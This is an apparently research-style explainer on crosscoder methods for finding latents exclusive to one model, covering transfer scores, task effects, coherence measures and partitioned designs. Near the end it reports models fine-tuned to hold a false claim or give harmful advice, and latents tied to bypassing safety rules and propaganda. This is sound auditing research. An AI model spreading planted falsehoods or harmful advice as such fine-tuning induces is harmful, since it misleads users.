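The same method could also test the divergent latents in a base model and its fine-tuned version. One would translate a steering vector that works in the base model, using only shared latents with low cosine similarity, and add the result to the fine-tuned model. If it had the original effect, those latents would represent the same concepts in new directions. A failure would be harder to interpret, since it could mean that the latents represent different concepts in the two models or that too few of them relate to the chosen behaviour.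 Repeating the translation with the same number of high-cosine latents would help distinguish these explanations.

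## What other tests of exclusivity have been proposed?

A latent's decoder norms come from the same training run that assigned concepts to latents, so they can't reveal errors in that assignment. Other proposals also use the models' behaviour, the encoder's inputs, or a division of the dictionary that is fixed before training.

### Carrying a latent's effect to the other model

Jiralerspong and Bricken reason that if a latent is exclusive to one model, its effect on that model's behaviour should resist transfer to the other. Their exclusivity score tests this in five steps:

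1. Run both models on the same text and train a linear map from each model's activations to the other's, without using the crosscoder. Training minimises the squared error, plus a penalty that makes the two maps undo each other.
2. Use the map to translate the latent's decoder vector into the other model's activation space.
3. Add the original vector to its own model and the translated vector to the other model, at ten strengths, while both answer three open prompts such as "What's on your mind?"
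4. Have a language model, Claude 4.1 Opus, rate the similarity of the two effects from 1 (completely different) to 5 (nearly identical).
5. Subtract the rating from 6.

A latent scores 5 if its effect does not carry over at all and 1 if it carries over almost perfectly. The judge is told to ignore incoherent text and compare only the direction in which each model's answers move.

Jiralerspong and Bricken used the score on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B to compare a standard crosscoder with their own design, which reserves some latents for each model before training. They took 500 shared latents and 500 exclusive latents per model from each crosscoder. In their own design they sampled the exclusive latents at random from the reserved ones, and in the standard crosscoder they used the 500 most extreme norm ratios in each direction. They then removed three kinds of latents:

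- dead latents
- latents whose written explanation let a judge sort fewer than 80% of 20 texts correctly into those that activate the latent and those that don't
- latents without a clear steering effect in their own model, since these have no effect to transfer

The partitioned design's exclusive latents mostly scored near 5. The scores of the standard crosscoder's exclusive latents formed two peaks, with many more latents at 1. Many latents with extreme decoder norms therefore had effects that a linear map could reproduce in the other model. Shared latents had almost the same distribution of scores in both designs, so the partitioned crosscoder's latents aren't harder to transfer in general.

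Jiralerspong and Bricken also checked 25 of the judge's ratings by hand. Even if people agreed with all 25, the result would be compatible with an error rate as high as 11%. One of their published examples has a debatable rating. The judge rated the effects of a legal-language latent on Llama and Qwen as nearly identical. The latent made Llama talk about deadlines and problems, while Qwen, given the translated vector, first repeated "the user is the user" and then produced broken sentences about both "the question" and "the problem".

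### Does a failed transfer mean that the other model lacks the concept?

A latent can also score 5 because the map is poor. Jiralerspong and Bricken list the map's quality among the score's limitations, and a calculation shows why rare concepts are most at risk.

Suppose both models have a concept with activity $f$. Its direction is $u$ in the first model and $v$ in the second, both of length 1. Let $n$ be everything else that the first model's activations contain along $u$, and $y'$ the rest of the second model's activation. As a simplification, assume that $f$ is unrelated to $n$ and $y'$, and that the first model's activity along $u$ is uncorrelated with its activity in other directions. The least-squares map then sends $u$ to

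$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[f^2]\,v+\mathbb{E}[n\,y']}{\mathbb{E}[f^2]+\mathbb{E}[n^2]}.$$

The first term is the correct translation. The second comes from other concepts that overlap with $u$, which superposition makes almost unavoidable. The table shows the coefficient of $v$ for a concept with strength 10 whenever it is active, if $\mathbb{E}[n^2]=0.1$.

| Concept is active on | $\mathbb{E}[f^2]$ | Coefficient of $v$ |
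|---|---|---|
| 1 token in 100 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 1 token in 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| 1 token in 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

For the rarest concept, the translated vector may consist mostly of other concepts. Steering with it would push the second model towards those concepts, and the judge would correctly rate the two effects as different. The latent would score 5 even though both models have the concept.

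The latents with perfect scores suggest that this happens. Jiralerspong and Bricken list a random sample of six from each model. The Llama latents include one for descriptions of hiking trails and one for severe winter weather. The Qwen latents include one for leap years and one for the terminology of Django, a web framework. It is hard to believe that either model lacks any of these concepts. Their published example of a highly exclusive latent makes Llama talk about floating islands, while the translated vector makes Qwen repeat phrases about "the user".

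Qwen's answers mention "the user" again and again in three of the five published examples, though the three latents concern floating islands, question-and-answer dialogue and legal language. This may simply be how Qwen breaks down under strong steering. The printed formula offers another possible explanation. The map has the form $Wx+c$, and the formula adds the constant $c$ to each translated decoder vector as well. But a decoder vector represents a change in the activation, and the map turns a change $d$ into

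$$W(x+d)+c-(Wx+c)=Wd.$$

The constant cancels, so it shouldn't be in the translated vector. If Jiralerspong and Bricken followed the formula as printed, they added the same irrelevant vector to every translation.

How often latents are active could also affect the comparison between the two crosscoder designs. If the reserved latents are active less often than the standard crosscoder's most extreme latents, they would transfer worse for that reason alone. Comparing latents with similar frequencies would remove this problem. The proportion of shared latents that score 5 gives a rough estimate of how often the map fails to transfer a latent when both models have the concept.

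By Jiralerspong and Bricken's test, a latent can be exclusive to one model even if the other model has learned the concept well. One of their Qwen latents controls how closely the model follows the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Without steering, Qwen refuses to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Adding the latent's vector produces propaganda, and subtracting it produces a more truthful answer. The latent scores 5, from which they conclude that Llama has no direction that corresponds linearly to Qwen's, not that Llama hasn't learned the Party's positions.

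### Comparing a latent's effect on a task

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, compare snapshots of one model during pre-training, so they need no map between architectures. They measure how much each latent helps a snapshot with a particular task, rather than using open-ended steering. One such task is choosing the verb form that agrees with the subject.

For a sentence with one correct and one wrong continuation, they start from

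$$m=\log p(\text{wrong})-\log p(\text{correct}).$$

The indirect effect (IE) of a latent is the change in $m$ when the latent's activation is set to zero. A positive value means that removing the latent makes the wrong answer relatively more likely, so the latent was helping. Bayazit and colleagues estimate these effects with integrated gradients, a method that approximates the result of removing a latent from the slopes of the model's output. The Relative Indirect Effect compares two snapshots:

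$$\text{RelIE}=\frac{|\text{IE}_2|}{|\text{IE}_1|+|\text{IE}_2|}.$$

This measure takes the sum form of the relative decoder norm and replaces the norms with effects. A value near 1 means the latent matters for the task only in the second snapshot. For three snapshots, Bayazit and colleagues divide each snapshot's effect by the sum of all three, which gives three numbers that add to 1.

They applied this to Pythia-1B after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens of training. The model's accuracy on subject-verb agreement is above 90% at 4 billion tokens and stays roughly level after that. Most of the 100 latents with the largest effects matter at both 4 and 286 billion tokens, but many matter at only one of the two. A latent for prepositions, for instance, has the values 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99. The model therefore seems to keep changing how it does the task after its accuracy stops improving, which a test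 of accuracy alone would not show.

To see how this measure relates to decoder norms, consider a single token. Removing a latent with activation $f$ takes $f\,d_c$ away from the activation of snapshot $c$. If $g_c$ is the slope of $m$ with respect to that activation, the effect is approximately $-f\,(g_c\cdot d_c)$. The activation is the same for both snapshots and cancels, so

$$\text{RelIE}\approx\frac{s_2\,\|d_2\|}{s_1\,\|d_1\|+s_2\,\|d_2\|},$$

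where $s_c$ is how strongly the task depends on the latent's direction in snapshot $c$. This is the relative decoder norm with each norm weighted by its relevance to the task. A latent with equal norms gets a RelIE of 0.9 if the second snapshot depends on its direction nine times as strongly as the first does. The decoder norms would give no sign of this difference.

However, the measure can't correct a false zero. If the L1 penalty has removed a latent's decoder vector for one snapshot, the latent's effect there is also zero, so it looks exclusive by both measures. Bayazit and colleagues trained with a penalty on the summed decoder norms, so Complete Shrinkage and Latent Decoupling could both affect their results.

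RelIE can mislead in other ways. The absolute values hide the sign, so a latent that helps one snapshot and harms the other equally gets 0.5, the same score as a latent with identical effects in both. A snapshot that gives more confident answers may show larger effects for all latents. If every effect were twice as large in the second snapshot, a latent that both snapshots use in the same way would get 0.67. For a latent unrelated to the task, the formula divides one tiny number by another, which is why Bayazit and colleagues select latents with large effects before comparing them. They also note that gradient methods don't strictly guarantee a causal relationship.

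They set no fixed cutoff for calling a latent specific to one snapshot. In their examples from BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model, they list a latent with a value of 0.62 at the earliest snapshot as specific to it and one with 0.56 as shared with the next. Whether a latent counts as exclusive also depends on the task. A latent specific to one snapshot for verb agreement might matter equally in all of them for another task.

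### Which activations turn a latent on?

Decoder norms don't show which of the encoder's input activations determine whether a latent is active. *fmxcoders* measures this separately in crosscoders that cover eight layers of a single model.

Its norm coherence score divides the sum of a latent's decoder norms by the largest of them. This gives 1 if only one layer has a nonzero decoder vector and 8 if all eight vectors are equally long. (For two models, it would be $1+r$, which is 1 divided by the relative norm $R$ of the model with the longer vector.)

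Functional coherence applies the same formula to the encoder's inputs. To calculate it, one sets one layer's activations to zero, leaves the others alone and records how much the latent's activation changes as a fraction of its original value. Averaging over text gives a dependence $S_\ell$ for each layer $\ell$, and

$$c^{f}=\frac{\sum_\ell S_\ell}{\max_\ell S_\ell}.$$

A latent that depends on one layer alone gets 1, and one that depends equally on all eight gets 8.

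For a standard crosscoder on Pythia-410M, latents average above 7 on norm coherence but only about 2 on functional coherence. Their decoder norms suggest that they span nearly all the layers, but one or two layers largely determine when most of them are active. In a related design trained on Gemma 2 2B, a latent for US states and cities scores 6.7 on norm coherence and 6.9 on functional coherence, while a latent for digits scores 5.8 and 1.0.

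These results concern layers, not models, but they suggest that decoder norms alone can't show that both models contribute to a "shared" latent. Equal norms mean that the latent helps reconstruct both models' activations, but the encoder might still use information from only one model to decide when to activate it.

This wouldn't show that the other model lacks the concept. Suppose both models represent a concept at strength 1 on the same tokens, and the encoder gives weight $w$ to the chat model and $1-w$ to the base model. The activation is

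$$w\cdot1+(1-w)\cdot1=1$$

whatever $w$ is. An encoder that relies on the chat model alone works as well as one that relies on both equally. Combining two noisy signals would help if their noise were independent, but it hardly helps if the noise is similar. With a correlation of 0.9, equal weights reduce the noise variance by only 5%. For closely related models, then, training has little reason to use both, and functional coherence could be low for a concept that they fully share.

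The paper's own crosscoder design, the fmxcoder, links each latent's weights across layers and randomly hides some layers from the encoder during training. Together, these changes roughly doubled average functional coherence on the same language model. The low value for standard crosscoders must therefore reflect how the dictionary was trained as well as how the model represents its concepts.

Setting the base model's activations to zero might help show whether a chat-only latent represents a new concept or an old one in new contexts, which decoder norms can't show. If the concept is old and the latent covers only the new contexts, the latent has to stay inactive wherever the base model also has the concept. The encoder could do this by subtracting the base model's signal from the chat model's. Zeroing the base activations would then activate the latent in the old contexts too. If the concept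 is new, the base model has no such signal to subtract, so zeroing its activations should matter much less. The test would have to include tokens where the latent is normally inactive, and it could miss an old concept if the encoder distinguishes the contexts in some other way.

### Deciding the class before training

All the tests so far examine a finished latent. One can also decide before training which latents may be exclusive.

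Mishra-Sharma and colleagues designate some latents as shared and give them identical decoder vectors in both models. These latents have a penalty coefficient 10 to 20% of the normal one, and the loss as printed counts the common vector's length once instead of once per model. Their penalty is therefore 5 to 10% of that for ordinary latents with the same two vectors. The remaining latents can be shared or exclusive, and researchers classify them afterwards by decoder norm, so the method still requires a cutoff.

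With designated shared latents, most of the exclusive latents in the comparison of a base model with an assistant related to tool use or chatbot behaviour. The two models still had about equal numbers of exclusive latents, so there was still reason to suspect that some were old concepts in new contexts. Kassem and colleagues also tried designated shared latents on their ten narrowly fine-tuned models, and in six of them found a latent that controlled the trained behaviour.

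Dedicated Feature Crosscoders, the partitioned design of Jiralerspong and Bricken, fix both classes in advance. They divide the dictionary into a set $A$ for one model, a set $B$ for the other and a shared set $S$. Leaving out the constants and the small term for dead latents, training minimises

$$\Big\|h^A-\sum_{j\in A\cup S}f_j\,d_j^A\Big\|^2+\Big\|h^B-\sum_{j\in B\cup S}f_j\,d_j^B\Big\|^2.$$

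A latent in $A$ has a decoder vector of exactly zero in model B, and its encoder uses only model A's activations. Its relative decoder norm is therefore 1 or 0, depending on which model is in the numerator. A choice made before training fixes this ratio, so it no longer contains any information.

The partitioned design reserves latents for exclusive concepts, so they don't have to compete with shared ones. Jiralerspong and Bricken measured the benefit in their toy model, where 102 of 2,048 concepts are exclusive, 51 to each imaginary model. They counted a concept as recovered if some latent's decoder vector had a cosine above 0.8 with it. Over five training runs per setting, the partitioned design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared latents. The advantage was largest when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts,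 which is probably the case for real models.

The partitioned design usually produced more false positives too. Some of its exclusive latents represented shared concepts, and others matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good trade for safety audits because an auditor can discard a false lead but can't investigate a concept the crosscoder missed. However, they used only one cutoff for the other two designs, calling a latent exclusive if $R$ was above 0.8 or below 0.2, which allows the shorter vector to be up to a quarter as long as the longer one. A looser cutoff would find more exclusive concepts in those crosscoders but also more false positives. Comparing the designs at the same number of false positives would show how much better the partition is.

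The partition requires choosing a size instead of a cutoff. Reserving 5% of a 2,048-latent dictionary for each toy model would give each one 102 latents for its 51 exclusive concepts. At least half of these latents would have to stay dead, duplicate others or represent something that isn't exclusive. In a real comparison, nobody knows how many exclusive latents are needed. Jiralerspong and Bricken tried three sizes for Llama and Qwen.

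| Crosscoder | Reserved latents per model | Qwen latent for Party alignment | Qwen latent for Taiwan | Llama latent for American exceptionalism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | Found | Not found | Not found |
| 1% reserved | 1,310 | Found | Not found | Found |
| 3% reserved | 3,932 | Found | Not found | Found |
| 5% reserved, three runs | About 6,553 | Found in 3 | Found in 2 | Found in 2 |

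A larger partition seems to yield more specific concepts, but American exceptionalism was absent from one of the 5% runs even though it appeared in both smaller partitions. A concept's absence from a partition is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it. The standard crosscoder's latent for Party alignment ranked 1,898th by relative decoder norm, so a list of the 500 most extreme latents would have left it out.

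In one 5% run, 5,129 of the latents reserved for Qwen and 4,133 of those reserved for Llama were alive and interpretable. Claude flagged 602 of these as potentially important, mostly because they concerned general safety topics such as violence, sexual content and hacking. Only five latents had both a clear interpretation as a difference between the models and a clear steering effect. Jiralerspong and Bricken say that most latents in the partitions don't capture meaningful differences in behaviour, and they recommend the method as a first screening. But when they compared GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model, they found a latent for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text, a difference they hadn't known about.

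Several topics appear in both models' partitions, including hacking instructions, medical misinformation and attempts to bypass safety rules. Jiralerspong and Bricken speculate that the two models may implement the same safety behaviour differently, but Latent Decoupling would produce the same overlap. Comparing when the two latents are active would help distinguish these explanations, since each reserved latent's encoder uses only one model. If a Qwen latent and a Llama latent are nearly always active on the same text, the concept is probably shared and the partition has split it. In preliminary tests on base and fine-tuned models, Jiralerspong and Bricken encountered such mirrored latents and found that the method can struggle there.

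### Selecting latents after narrow fine-tuning

Kassem and colleagues designed the Delta-Crosscoder for models whose fine-tuning changed very little. They set aside 20% of the dictionary for shared latents and give these a larger budget of active latents. The other 80% have to explain the difference between the two models' activations. An extra loss term measures how well they do this:

$$\Big\|\left(h^{\text{ft}}-h^{\text{base}}\right)-\sum_{j\notin S}f_j\left(d_j^{\text{ft}}-d_j^{\text{base}}\right)\Big\|^2.$$

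Here "ft" stands for the fine-tuned model and $S$ for the shared latents. The training text includes 200,000 ordinary prompts, half answered by the base model and half by the fine-tuned one. Both models process all of this text, which makes their differences more prominent without requiring the fine-tuning data.

A latent outside $S$ isn't necessarily exclusive, so Kassem and colleagues still select their top three by relative decoder norm. This ranking doesn't quite match the loss, which rewards any difference between a latent's two decoder vectors, including one in direction. A latent whose vectors have equal length and a cosine of 0.5 could explain much of what fine-tuning changed, but it would never reach the top three. Ranking latents by the length of the difference between the two vectors, multiplied by the latent's typical activation, would find it.

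They report a false-positive rate of 0% against other crosscoder designs, but they count a false positive only when the method finds no working latent for a fine-tuned model, which most people would call a miss. By the usual definition, most of their lists of three latents contain false positives, because usually only the top latent worked.

From their steering tests, Kassem and colleagues also interpret some "fine-tuning-specific" latents as capabilities that the base model already has but doesn't normally express. One fine-tuned model had learned the false claim that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F. The base model correctly disagrees with this, but it agreed after they added the latent's vector to its activations. The main latent in the models fine-tuned on harmful advice likewise produced harmful behaviour in the base model.

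This is a success for an auditor, since the latent identifies what fine-tuning brought out. The same latent would count as shared under the logic of the exclusivity score, because its effect carries over to the other model even without a map.
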